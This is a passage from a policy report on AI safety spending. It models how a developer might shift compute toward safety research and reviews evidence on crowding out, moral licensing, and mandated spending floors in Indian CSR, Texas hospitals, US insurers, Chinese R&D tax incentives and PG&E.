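Gan does not model the race between developers, and asks instead which use of compute a single developer should cut when it has to do more safety research. At the start, the developer devotes 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Gan calls this "full speed". Total compute doubles every six months. Over 18 months, the developer goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts.

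The speed of progress depends on the square root of the compute in capabilities research, so halving that compute cuts the speed by only about 29 percent at any given moment. The slower developer also benefits from having more compute later on, and finishes just 4.1 months late. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that reduces every later danger. At any time, the monthly rate of catastrophe is

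(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Operating a model at its current level for another month carries a danger h, and each further step in capability carries a danger k. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also adds months of exposure to h. If H is the total of these monthly rates, the probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed that probability is 75 percent. Gan then lets a regulator shift compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months. Under each rule below, capabilities research keeps its 50 percent.

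| Rule | Safety share | Customer share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change, 30% of the way through | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

The last rule reduces the probability to 51 percent with the same loss to customers because it does the safety work early. Knowledge gained in the first months protects against nearly all of the future danger. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early, because models are weaker then and there is less compute to run them on. A floor that started low and rose over time, as the AI Futures Project proposes for reasons outside Gan's model, would instead require less safety work early and more later.

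Taking the compute from capabilities research instead of customers reduces the hazard by 25 percent more per percentage point moved, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. Each point taken from customers lowers their service by 0.39 units on Gan's index, so research is the better source if each point taken from it lowers their service by less than about 0.49 units.

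How much customers lose when compute is taken from research depends on how much they can use once the capabilities work is finished. If they can use all the compute it frees, their share rises to 95 percent, so each month of delay deprives them of a lot of compute. They then lose 0.66 units when a point is taken from research, and the compute should come from their share instead. The loss is only 0.37 units if they can't use more than the original 45 percent, in which case the compute should come from research. Customers lose the same amount from either source when they would receive 63.5 percent of compute afterward, which Gan calls the funding threshold.

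If capabilities research takes more than 64 percent of compute to begin with, it is the better source of extra safety compute, however much compute customers could use later. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. Gan acknowledges that the threshold also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. Under other plausible rates, it ranges from 36.5 percent to 240 percent, and a threshold above 100 percent means that the compute should always come from research.

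The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on assumed risks and is not a forecast. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan based the productivity of safety research on another of the group's judgments, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, the same kind of rule lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases the rule cuts H roughly in half, a proportion that reflects how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. If developers learned nothing from safety research, moving compute to it from capabilities research would increase the danger by prolonging exposure to the risk.

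Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months of progress are over, and the result depends heavily on this. In one test where the danger continues afterward, a constant rule with the same limit on lost service leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

Outside research could also affect whether a developer does better to slow capabilities research or to spend more on safety. Gan assumes that half of what the developer learns about safety at the starting shares requires no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. If that fraction were nine tenths, extra safety compute would add little, and slowing capabilities research would always be the better choice. Results from an outside fund would likewise require no compute from the developer, so a very productive fund would strengthen the case for slowing capabilities research and weaken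 the case for the developer to increase its own safety budget.

The developer in Gan's model has no aims of its own and divides its compute exactly as the regulator tells it to. The model therefore can't predict whether relabelling or crowding out would happen, only how they would affect the probability of catastrophe. A developer that reached a 14.8 percent safety share by renaming capabilities work would leave that probability at 75 percent. Gan also considers safety research that may advance capabilities. A regulator who has to fix the shares without knowing whether it does can end up with a risk almost 6 percentage points higher than one who knows.

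## Experiments on whether one good act displaces another

Whether a developer cuts its own safety work after paying into a fund depends partly on how people behave when they share a burden or have just done something good. Experimenters can test this by randomly choosing who must contribute and comparing what people do next. Most participants have been students, parents and online workers, so the results apply to AI developers only by analogy.

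### Compulsory and voluntary contributions

Under the neutrality result in the previous section, a tax spent on a public good should displace voluntary contributions dollar for dollar. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested this prediction on 108 economics students playing in groups of three. Each student in the untaxed groups had seven tokens and chose how many to invest for the group. If every member invested three tokens, each earned 61 cents, and nobody could earn more by changing only their own investment. If every member invested six, each earned 109 cents, but any one of them could then earn more by investing less.

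Andreoni built a compulsory investment of two tokens per student into the taxed groups' payoffs and let the students decide how many of their other five tokens to invest. The tax didn't change which total investment paid best, so students who cared only about money should have cut their voluntary investment from three tokens to one.

Over 20 rounds, the untaxed students invested an average of 2.78 tokens. The taxed students invested 3.35, of which 1.35 were voluntary. The two-token tax therefore displaced 1.43 tokens of voluntary investment, a crowding-out rate of 71.5%. Students changed groups every four rounds, and in the last round with each group the rate was 84%. Andreoni also ran a version in which he told students openly that they had to invest at least two tokens, and the average was again 3.35.

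Part of the increase occurred because the tax ruled out investments of zero tokens or one, which made up about 16% of choices in the untaxed groups. Raising those choices to two tokens would have added about 0.25 tokens to the average, nearly half of the 0.57 that the tax added. But the taxed students also invested four tokens or more 39% of the time, compared with 26% for the untaxed students. Andreoni suggests that generous students worried less about others exploiting them when everyone had to invest something. This resembles the argument that a spending floor lets each developer count on its rivals to spend too.

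Crowding-out rates vary too much between studies for Andreoni's 71.5% to be applied to a safety levy. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann's *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* repeated his conditions and found almost complete crowding out. Andreoni also reviews studies of real donations to charities and public radio, which found rates of only 5% to 28%. He points out that he deliberately removed sympathy, social pressure and attachment to a cause from his experiment, all of which may keep real donors giving.

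The students also had no reason to prefer their own tokens in the pool to someone else's, so the experiment fits a developer's general safety research better than it fits the developer's tests of its own next model.

Even the prospect of a public fund might reduce voluntary spending. Hall's *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* studied groups in which the government would tax everyone to provide a public good if voluntary contributions fell short. People contributed less with this backup than without it. A developer that expects a levy to pay for neglected research next year has a similar reason to put off funding it.

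### A fine that parents treated as a price

Payment can also change what people think they owe. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with children whose parents picked them up late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six of the centers fine parents 10 shekels per child for being more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness at those centers nearly doubled. The researchers removed the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness did not fall.

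One explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call "intuitively powerful", is that parents had felt obliged to come on time, and the fine turned the extra childcare into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty can change what people know about their situation. For example, parents might conclude from a small fine that lateness isn't very serious.

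Ten centers are a small sample, and the result doesn't hold everywhere. A French city that fined late parents got the opposite result. It had involved parents in designing the fine and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. It also scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the family's income, and could exclude a child as a last resort. This was not a controlled experiment, so it can't show which of these features mattered, but it suggests that a penalty need not weaken the duty behind it.

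The day-care fine is only loosely comparable to a safety levy, because a developer pays the same levy on its revenue whether or not it skips a test. A civil penalty, such as SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, is closer. A company that already weighs every penalty against its profits has little sense of obligation to lose, but the engineers who run its tests may have more. If they start to see breaking the rule as something the company can pay for, they might stop objecting when a manager wants to break it.

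### Employers' good deeds and workers' honesty

The experiment closest to a developer giving to a safety fund tested the effect of a firm's charitable giving on its workers. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2020) set up a firm and hired more than 1,500 workers, who did not know they were in an experiment. When the firm presented itself as giving to charity, 24% more workers shirked their main duties, an increase from roughly 21% of workers to 26%.

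*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* attributes the increase to moral licensing, which means behaving worse after a good deed because the deed seems to have earned permission. In this case the firm did the good deed, not the workers. If licensing can pass from a firm to its staff in this way, a developer's gift could make engineers less careful even if another department approved it.

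Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found the opposite. They hired online workers to fill in contact forms on websites and offered a bonus for phoning the sites' owners. They secretly owned the websites and phone numbers, so they could see who skipped the work or claimed a bonus for a call they never made. Workers who had read about either the employer's social and environmental commitments or its code of ethics cheated less than workers who had read about neither.

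Warning workers that the employer might monitor them also reduced cheating, but messages about the employer's values did little to reduce it further among workers who had been warned. Burbano and Chiles found suggestive evidence that the warning made workers feel less trusted, which kept the messages from creating a sense of shared values.

An earlier study of full-time American workers by Burbano and Chiles (*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, 2018) found that people said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good, because they would feel worse about it. These participants had ordinary jobs, which makes them somewhat more like a developer's staff, but they only said what they would do.

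The results may conflict because a gift differs from a statement of values, or because the tasks differed. The employer's apparent motives may also matter. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, Meier and Cassar paid about 3,000 online workers to write advertising slogans. They concluded that workers react badly when a firm uses good causes in a calculated way to raise profits. If engineers react similarly, a safety gift they see as public relations could do more harm than one they believe in.

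A firm's good works also affect who wants to work there. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* reports a field experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers, in which advertising a job as socially oriented attracted employees who were more productive. A developer known for paying for safety might attract more conscientious staff, and this benefit would not appear in an experiment on its existing staff.

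### Moral licensing after the replications

List and Momeni's explanation draws on a large psychological literature that has held up poorly. In the founding study (Monin and Miller, 2001), participants who had picked a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Later studies reported licensing in charity, honesty, environmental behavior and shopping.

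*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) combined the early experiments and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who has just done a good deed behaves worse than about 62% of people who haven't. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) found a similar average effect, but the size varied by culture.

These averages are probably too high. The 2015 review found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals had left weak results unpublished. When other researchers corrected the estimate for this bias, one method reduced it to 0.18 and another to −0.05, a slight effect in the opposite direction.

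Replications avoid some of this bias because researchers fix their methods in advance and report whatever they find. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with samples 2.5 times as large. They compared 25 findings with the original results.

| Finding | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing: a good act led to worse behavior | 73% | 8% |
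| Consistency: a good act led to better behavior | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% consists of just two findings, one of them only marginally significant. In the clearer one, people who earned money through a platform with a social purpose then reported their income less honestly. Donnelly and colleagues also calculate that the typical original study had only about a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, which makes false positives and exaggerated estimates more likely.

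Replications of Monin and Miller's experiment have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, a large collaborative project, reproduced the effect, but it was smaller. Xiao, Li and Au (2024), with 932 participants, later found almost no effect in one of the two original scenarios and a reversed effect in the other. Chambers (2024), in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, endorsed that replication after peer review. For environmental behavior, the preregistered replication in *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) found no evidence that people treat one green act as an excuse to skip the next.

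*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) makes the best remaining case for licensing. It argues that people behave a little worse after a good deed because others now think well of them, not because they think well of themselves. If so, licensing should appear when someone is watching and disappear when people sit alone at a computer, as participants did in Donnelly and colleagues' replications.

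Rotella and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.51 when participants knew that others would see their choices and about zero when nobody was watching. But the 0.51 comes from 11 results with 546 people, and its margin of error runs from zero to 0.79. The observed and unobserved experiments also differed in other ways. A large experiment in which participants were randomly assigned to be observed or not would be a much better test.

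If Rotella and colleagues are right, publicity could be a problem for safety funds. A developer gets credit for a gift because outsiders hear about it, and that credit might protect it from criticism when it releases a model too early. But outsiders see little of a developer's internal testing, so it isn't clear whether a developer deciding how much to test resembles the observed or the unobserved participants.

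### When one good act leads to another

The strongest evidence for consistency comes from a sales technique called the foot in the door, in which someone asks for a small favor and then a larger one. Ferguson's (2024) meta-analysis found that people who had agreed to a small prosocial request were more likely to help again, with an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Doing something good did not reliably lead to more good behavior in any other kind of study it covered. Donnelly and colleagues' replications add some further support, having found consistency in five cases, all of them about charitable giving or the environment.

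A developer's first contribution to a fund could work like the small favor if the fund's managers then asked for something harder, such as access to an unreleased model. The contribution would lose this advantage if no further request followed.

Psychologists have proposed that licensing, where one good deed makes people less likely to do another, tends to follow deeds that are recent, concrete or free, while people tend to stay consistent after deeds that are distant, costly or part of how they see themselves. They also expect more licensing from people who see a good deed as progress toward a goal than from people who see it as a sign of commitment.

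If the condition about cost applied to companies, a gift of model credits that a developer could easily spare would be riskier than a gift of compute that it needed. But Donnelly and colleagues say that researchers still don't understand these conditions well, and much of the evidence for them comes from the literature that has replicated poorly.

Ferguson also found that people who had done something bad were more likely to do something good afterward, with an effect of 0.27. If companies behave like this, they will tend to make safety gifts after incidents, as OpenAI did in September 2026. It would then be hard to tell from developers' records whether giving makes them less careful, because gifts and lapses would occur together even if it didn't.

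### From individuals to companies

A company's safety work depends on managers who set budgets and engineers who decide whether to spend another day on an odd test result. The experiments are more informative about the engineers, because List and Momeni, like Burbano and Chiles, measured how honestly people did paid work when they knew something about their employer's good deeds. But these workers had short-term jobs with a firm they barely knew, while a safety engineer may care about the work itself and has colleagues who would notice careless testing.

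Rotella and colleagues' analysis left out studies in which people took license from someone else's good deed. Its estimates therefore don't settle what engineers would do after their employer gives to a fund, or what managers would do if they had no part in approving the gift.

Budget decisions resemble these experiments even less. Managers can cut internal research because a fund now covers the same topic, without feeling virtuous about the gift. The students in Andreoni's experiment did something similar, but they were dividing a few tokens over an hour and 40 minutes. Several people handle a safety budget over months, and it has to cover work that the law requires.

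Audits could also weaken any effect of a gift, good or bad. In Burbano and Chiles's experiment, the employer's stated values made little difference once workers expected monitoring. A developer under close outside scrutiny might therefore see little change in its engineers' conduct after paying into a fund, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because it studied online workers filling in forms.

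Developers could test for moral licensing among their own staff at little cost. Before announcing a gift to a safety fund, a developer could tell a random half of its testing teams about it, then have every team check the same evaluation results, with known faults hidden in them. If the teams that knew about the gift caught fewer faults, licensing would be a real concern at that company. To find out whether managers also cut safety budgets, the developer would have to track their spending decisions for much longer.

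## Spending floors and safety budgets in other industries

Several governments have required companies in other industries to spend a fixed share of their money on a stated purpose, or rewarded them for doing so. These laws can serve as natural experiments because researchers could compare firms whose required spending changed with firms whose didn't. The firms were making decisions about real budgets over several years, unlike the students and online workers in the previous section. But none of them built AI, and the purposes ranged from village schools to hospital bills, so each case is comparable to only some parts of an AI developer's safety work.

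### Floors that pulled high spenders down

India's Companies Act of 2013 sets a target for larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR) causes such as education, health and the environment. The target applies to any company with a yearly profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), and to some less profitable companies with very large sales or net worth. A company that spends less can still comply by explaining why. The government's rules don't count money that a company spends in the normal course of business. A spending floor for AI could similarly exclude tests that the law already requires.

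Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, followed nearly 4,000 companies from 2012 to 2015, including some the law didn't cover. When the law took effect, the share of covered companies reporting any CSR spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Few companies had to disclose this spending beforehand, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero, so part of the increase may just be better reporting. But average spending also rose when they used only published figures.

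Better data existed on the largest companies because India's securities regulator had ordered the top 100 to disclose their CSR spending a year before the law took effect. Complete figures were available for 55 profitable companies in that group.

| Companies | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 | Total, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 that started below 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
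| 10 that started at 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Total spending rose, but the ten high spenders had started to treat the required minimum as an upper limit, and their cuts offset 40% of what the other 45 added.

Ten companies is a small sample, and companies that spend unusually much in one year often spend less in the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested whether this could explain the pattern. If companies were only drifting back toward the typical level of about 1%, those between 1% and 2% should have cut their spending, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. The test leaves out the ten companies at the top, so some of them may still have had an exceptionally generous 2014. Better evidence is that the companies' spending varied widely in 2014, but a year later a large group of them spent almost exactly 2%.

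Dharmapala and Khanna suggest the high spenders had been spending to build a reputation. A company that gives away 4% of its profit stands out when its rivals give nothing. Once the rivals give 2%, it might need to give 8% to stand out as clearly, and it may decide this isn't worth the money. Managers may also treat a number in a law as the proper amount. After Congress limited the tax deduction for an executive's ordinary salary to $1 million in 1993, some American companies that had been paying their chief executives less raised those salaries to $1 million.

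The reputation explanation could easily apply to AI. A developer known for taking safety seriously gets less credit for spending 12% on safety if the law makes all its rivals spend 10%. The explanation applies less well to testing and security work, which protect the developer itself.

Investors seem to have expected the Indian rule to cost companies money. When the government first announced it as a strict requirement in August 2010, companies just above the profit threshold lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their market value relative to companies just below it. A company that gives away 2% of its profit every year and gets nothing back should lose about 2% of its value. Dharmapala and Khanna attribute roughly one percentage point of the drop to the cost of compliance and disclosure. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, put the average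 drop at 4.1%. Shareholders would have had much less reason to worry if companies could have met the whole requirement by relabelling what they already did.

Letting companies explain a shortfall instead of spending the money weakened the rule considerably. Of 53 large companies with usable data, only about a third spent 2% or more in the first year. Nearly all the rest gave reasons for spending less, such as the difficulty of finding worthy causes in time. Dharmapala and Khanna did not find many of these reasons compelling.

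Texas has had a similar floor since 1993, when it began requiring nonprofit hospitals to spend at least 4% of their net patient revenue on charity care (free or discounted treatment for people who can't pay) to keep their tax exemption. Kennedy, Burney and colleagues (2010), in *Do non-profit hospitals provide more charity care*, examined the hospitals' finances from 1992 to 1997. Hospitals below the floor raised their spending to meet it, while those above it reduced theirs, though the reduction was only marginally statistically significant. On average, the law did not increase charity care, even though a growing share of Texans had no insurance.

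Some of this may have happened without the law, because hospitals tend to move back toward the average after an unusually high or low year. There was no overall increase because fewer than one in five hospitals started below 4%. The floor required nothing new from the rest, and their small cuts were enough to offset the gains.

In 1995 Texas let hospitals subtract bad debts (bills that patients never paid) from revenue before calculating the 4% they had to provide in charity care. A hospital with $500 million in patient revenue and $50 million in bad debts then had to provide $18 million of charity care instead of $20 million. Hospitals with higher profit margins cut their charity care after the change. They could presumably have afforded to maintain it, so they seem to have cut it because the legal minimum fell.

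Texas hospitals as a group now spend far more than the minimum. Most comply by spending at least 5% of net patient revenue on community benefits, including 4% on charity care, according to the Texas Hospital Association's *Texas Sets the Standard*. The association's *2026 Charity Care Explainer* (2026) reports that in 2024 nonprofit hospitals provided $3.4 billion, or 162%, more in charity care and government-sponsored care for the poor than the 4% standard would require. The association represents the hospitals, and a statewide total can't show how many of them are close to 4%. Still, the figure is evidence against the idea that a whole industry's spending must eventually fall to the required minimum.

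The tax exemption makes Texas a useful comparison for AI. A hospital keeps the whole exemption at 4% and gains nothing more from it at 6%. Similarly, if California let a developer reduce its liability by spending a set share on safety, spending more than that share would not reduce its liability further. The comparison is weaker on what determines the amount of work, because a hospital's charity care depends partly on how many uninsured people seek treatment there, while a developer decides how many tests to run.

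### A floor that raised spending

American health insurance is the clearest case of a floor that added spending. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims in plans for individuals and small groups, and at least 85% in plans for large groups. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. Under the 80% floor, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims owes them $1.

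*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) uses data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had usually been below the floor with insurers that had been above it or were exempt. For individual plans, the insurers below the floor had been paying out about 71% of premiums. After the rule took effect, that share rose by 7.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, nearly enough to reach the floor. Their spending on claims rose by about 5% in the first year and by more than 11% by the third. The three-year average was about 7%, or roughly $110 per insured person per year. The effect on group plans was smaller, at about 2%, and much less certain.

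Other parts of the same health law took effect at about the same time, but to explain these results they would have had to raise claims only at insurers below the floor, in proportion to how far below it each had been.

The insurers could have tried to relabel office expenses as medical ones, but they cut administrative spending by far too little to account for the rise in claims. Relabeling was probably harder because a claim is a payment to a doctor or hospital, so someone outside the insurer has a record of it.

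Insurers above the floor hardly changed what they spent. In states where some insurers had to raise their payouts, the insurers that were already complying paid out slightly more than similar insurers elsewhere, though the difference could be chance. In the individual market, 62% of the comparison group's customers were with nonprofit insurers, which did not have to pay refunds, and this weakens the comparison as a test of whether insurers above a floor cut their spending down to it. Still, the contrast with India makes sense. An insurer owes its customers the claims that their policies cover, so it can't easily cut those payments even when its ratio is well above 80%.

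Enforcement also seems to have mattered. Before 2011, 29 states already had minimum ratios, typically much lower ones. State officials often approved premiums based on an insurer's projected costs and did not later check what it had paid. In states with a minimum of at least 75% for individual plans, more than 40% of the coverage in 2010 was in plans that didn't meet it. The federal rule used the actual figures and made the penalty automatic.

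It is harder to say whether customers benefited. Congress wanted the rule to lower premiums, but there was no lasting drop. The rule gave insurers a reason to let costs rise, because an insurer stuck at $79 has to pay for the work of holding claims down, such as bargaining with hospitals, but must refund any savings to its customers. Some of the extra money may therefore have gone to hospitals as higher prices for the same treatment. Marone told the American Economic Association that the increase was so large that some of it had probably reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs.

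An AI developer that spends only what a floor requires would have a similar reason not to economize. Suppose its engineers find a way to run a safety experiment with half the chips. The company couldn't return the spare chips to product work, so it would have to use them for other safety work or keep running the experiment with all of them. Doing other safety work would be a real gain, but both options would count equally toward the floor.

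The insurer case fits an AI developer best when the developer pays outsiders, for instance to test a model before release, because the tester can confirm the payment as a hospital can. It fits much less well for research inside the company, because nobody outside sees a bill and people can dispute what counts as "safety" but not what counts as a hospital stay.

### Relabelled research in China

China's InnoCom program gives a tax cut to companies that spend a minimum share of their sales on research and development. The minimum is 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. Companies must also meet looser conditions on their products and staff. Those that qualify as high-tech enterprises pay 15% tax on their profit, compared with a standard rate of 25% since 2008.

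The tax saving from reaching the threshold can be much larger than the cost of reaching it. For example, a large company with sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million might report 7.5 million of research spending, or 2.5% of sales. If it reclassified another 1.5 million of its expenses as research, it would reach 3% and save 3 million yuan in tax every year without doing any more research.

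*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Many companies reported research shares at or just above the threshold for their own size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies paid low special tax rates before 2008 and showed no such clustering, but they began to cluster at 3% once the government withdrew those rates.

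Chen and colleagues estimated how much the program raised reported research by using companies far from each threshold to work out what the pattern would have looked like without it. By 2011, reported research in the range around the threshold was about 25% higher for large companies, 17% higher for medium ones and 10% higher for small ones than it would have been without the program. These averages include many companies that did not respond to the program. About half of the large companies that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, as did about four fifths of the small ones.

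Part of the increase was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with items such as office equipment, business travel and managers' salaries. At each threshold, the other administrative expenses dropped abruptly. Among large companies, the drop equaled 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of how companies choose between doing research and relabelling to the data, and estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled.

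Some of the companies behind that drop may actually have moved money from administration into research, or started recording research they used to overlook. But the rest of the reported research appears to have been real and useful. In the model, doubling a company's real research raises its productivity by 9%.

If AI developers relabelled spending at the same rate as the Chinese companies, a developer reporting a 10% safety share would actually spend about 7.6%. Developers could relabel more than that, because safety research is harder to distinguish from capabilities research than laboratory spending is from travel spending. The Chinese companies also found it hard to invent expenses outright because the tax authority had records of their suppliers' invoices, but such records don't show how a developer uses its own chips.

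However, five developers are much easier to monitor than 300,000 manufacturers. Chen and colleagues found that when companies can easily relabel spending, a threshold can work better than a tax credit for every unit of research, partly because inspectors can concentrate on the fewer companies that claim the reward. They also found that lower thresholds attract companies with more reason to relabel. This is a drawback of the AI Futures Project's suggestion to start an AI floor at about 5%, although its proposed requirement to publish the research would make relabelling harder.

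The Chinese program let companies decline the reward and carry on as before. A legal floor would also bind reluctant developers, who are probably the most likely to relabel other spending as safety spending. The study also provides little evidence about companies that were already well above the threshold, because its method assumes that the program did not affect them.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

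Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas to more than four million people in California, according to *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*, an account by the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA. Every three years the company asks the California Public Utilities Commission to approve its planned work, including maintenance and safety, which customers pay for through their bills. The approval set what customers paid but didn't ensure that the company spent the money on the work it had described.

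On September 9, 2010, a large PG&E gas pipeline ruptured under a neighborhood in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The gas caught fire, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. Federal investigators traced the rupture to a faulty weld in pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956, and found that the defect would have been visible at the time.

The commission then had the consulting firm Overland audit PG&E's spending on its main gas pipelines. CalCoastNews' *PG&G diverted safety funds to bonuses* (2015) reports that, according to the audit and a staff report, PG&E had diverted more than $100 million meant for safety and operations to executive bonuses and shareholder profits over 15 years. Since 1997, the company had also spent $95.4 million less on capital projects than it should have. A second audit in 2013 found a similar pattern for the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes.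 The Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* notes that the total included money for billing and administration as well as safety, and that Overland could not say exactly how PG&E had spent it.

PG&E disputed some of the second audit's findings and said it had recently spent more on improving the system than it received from customers, according to Claims Journal (2013). The consultancy Brattle also challenged the first audit. Its *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* compared 12 years of spending on PG&E's main gas pipelines and storage with the amounts the commission had authorized, and concluded that the company had spent at least as much as it was supposed to. Brattle attributes the difference between its findings and the audit's to the audit's methods and flaws, and testified to this before the commission.

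This dispute is hard to settle from outside. PG&E was a regulated monopoly that had to justify its plans to the state every few years, and two sets of professionals still couldn't agree on whether it had spent its safety money. AI developers submit no such budgets, so outsiders would probably find their safety spending even harder to check.

Spending the full amount might not have prevented the explosion either. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), the part of the commission that represents customers, argued in a legal brief that PG&E's choice of inspection method was one of its main failures. PG&E checked most of its pipelines for corrosion from the outside instead of sending an instrument through them. The Division said PG&E often chose this method because it was much cheaper, and that PG&E now admitted an internal inspection would have revealed the defects in the San Bruno pipe.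 It also said PG&E had abandoned a plan to replace 15 miles of pipe a year, and had replaced 25 miles over 11 years instead of the planned 165.

The advocates opposed PG&E in the case, so their brief gives one side. PG&E's lawyer accepted that the company was responsible for the accident, but denied that any operator would reasonably have done something after 1956 that could have prevented it. He also said that PG&E's practices had matched the industry's.

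PG&E also pointed out that regulators had audited its pipeline safety program and found no violations. The advocates replied that the audits had checked the company's written procedures and records. A PG&E witness agreed that the auditors did not dig up pipes. An audit of whether an AI developer has followed its own safety framework could have the same weakness if the auditors read the documents but never test the model.

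PG&E's safety funding did not excuse it from its duty to run a safe system. State regulators later imposed a $1.6 billion penalty, according to ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*. That penalty is about 17 times the $95.4 million that the audit reported missing from capital projects. The prospect of liability evidently hadn't been enough to make the company careful. The commission's staff now also report on how the big utilities spend their approved safety money, and a rule for AI could require similar reports.

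The comparison with AI is closest for a pledge such as OpenAI's 20%, where outsiders heard about a budget that managers could later use for something else. But PG&E was spending money from customers who had no other gas supplier, so they had a strong claim to see it spent as promised. A developer that underspends on a voluntary earmark keeps its own money. Engineers also knew how to find and replace a bad pipe, while for some AI risks nobody yet knows of an equivalent fix.

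### When floors add and when they replace

| Case | Firms below the line | Firms above the line | Relabelling or diversion | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2% of profit | Rose from 0.8% to 1.5% | Fell from 2.7% to 2.2% | Not measured | Effect on the causes not measured |
| Texas, 4% of patient revenue | Rose to the floor | Fell slightly, but uncertain | Not measured | No average rise in charity care |
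| US insurers, 80% or 85% of premiums | Rose nearly to the floor | Little change | Too small to explain the rise | Premiums did not fall, and the benefit to patients is unclear |
| China, 3% to 6% of sales | Many rose to the threshold | Not measured | About 24% of reported research | Real research raised productivity |
| PG&E, approved budgets with no floor | Spent too little, according to the audit | Does not apply | Diverted over $100 million, which Brattle disputes | Eight deaths, from a defect dating to 1956 |

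Spending floors reliably raised spending at firms that had been below them, even in India, where a company could comply by explaining in writing why it had spent less. A law that made a developer raise its safety share from 1% to 5% would very probably produce some real safety work.

Whether firms kept spending above the floor seems to depend on why they were doing so. Indian companies gave to charity largely by choice, and the most generous cut back when the law made giving ordinary. Insurers above 80% were paying bills they owed, and continued to do so. A developer's safety work includes both voluntary and obligatory spending. As in the economic models, the testing and security work that the law requires should hold up best. Long-term research is closer to Indian philanthropy, and a floor would put it at greater risk in the companies that now do the most of it.

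The total effect also depends on how spending is distributed before the law takes effect. Ten of the 55 large Indian companies accounted for more than half of the CSR money, so a modest cut by each of them greatly reduced the total. If one or two AI developers do most of the industry's safety research, as many people in the field believe, a floor well below their current spending could cause a similar drop. A floor above what the leaders spend would avoid that, but it would make every developer rush to find expenses it could count as safety spending.

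None of these rules specified what firms had to achieve with the money, so the results were mixed. The insurers are the best warning because they complied with their rule, mostly without tricks, and still did not deliver the lower premiums that Congress wanted.

Researchers could detect the cuts by India's high spenders only because the securities regulator had made the largest companies publish their spending a year before the floor took effect. No comparable record exists for AI developers, apart from Anthropic's figure for one week. If California adopts a floor, requiring developers to report their safety spending for a year beforehand would let researchers see whether the most careful developers cut back.

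## Industry-paid funds and insurance in other industries

A spending floor leaves the money with the company. Some industries have instead paid into shared funds. These funds either pay for harm, by cleaning up pollution or compensating victims, or pay for research, prevention or treatment.

A fund that compensates people for harm can cover costs that a careless company would otherwise pay, so the main danger is moral hazard. A research fund doesn't cover those costs, and the concerns are who controls its findings and whether companies point to the fund when asked to change their products.

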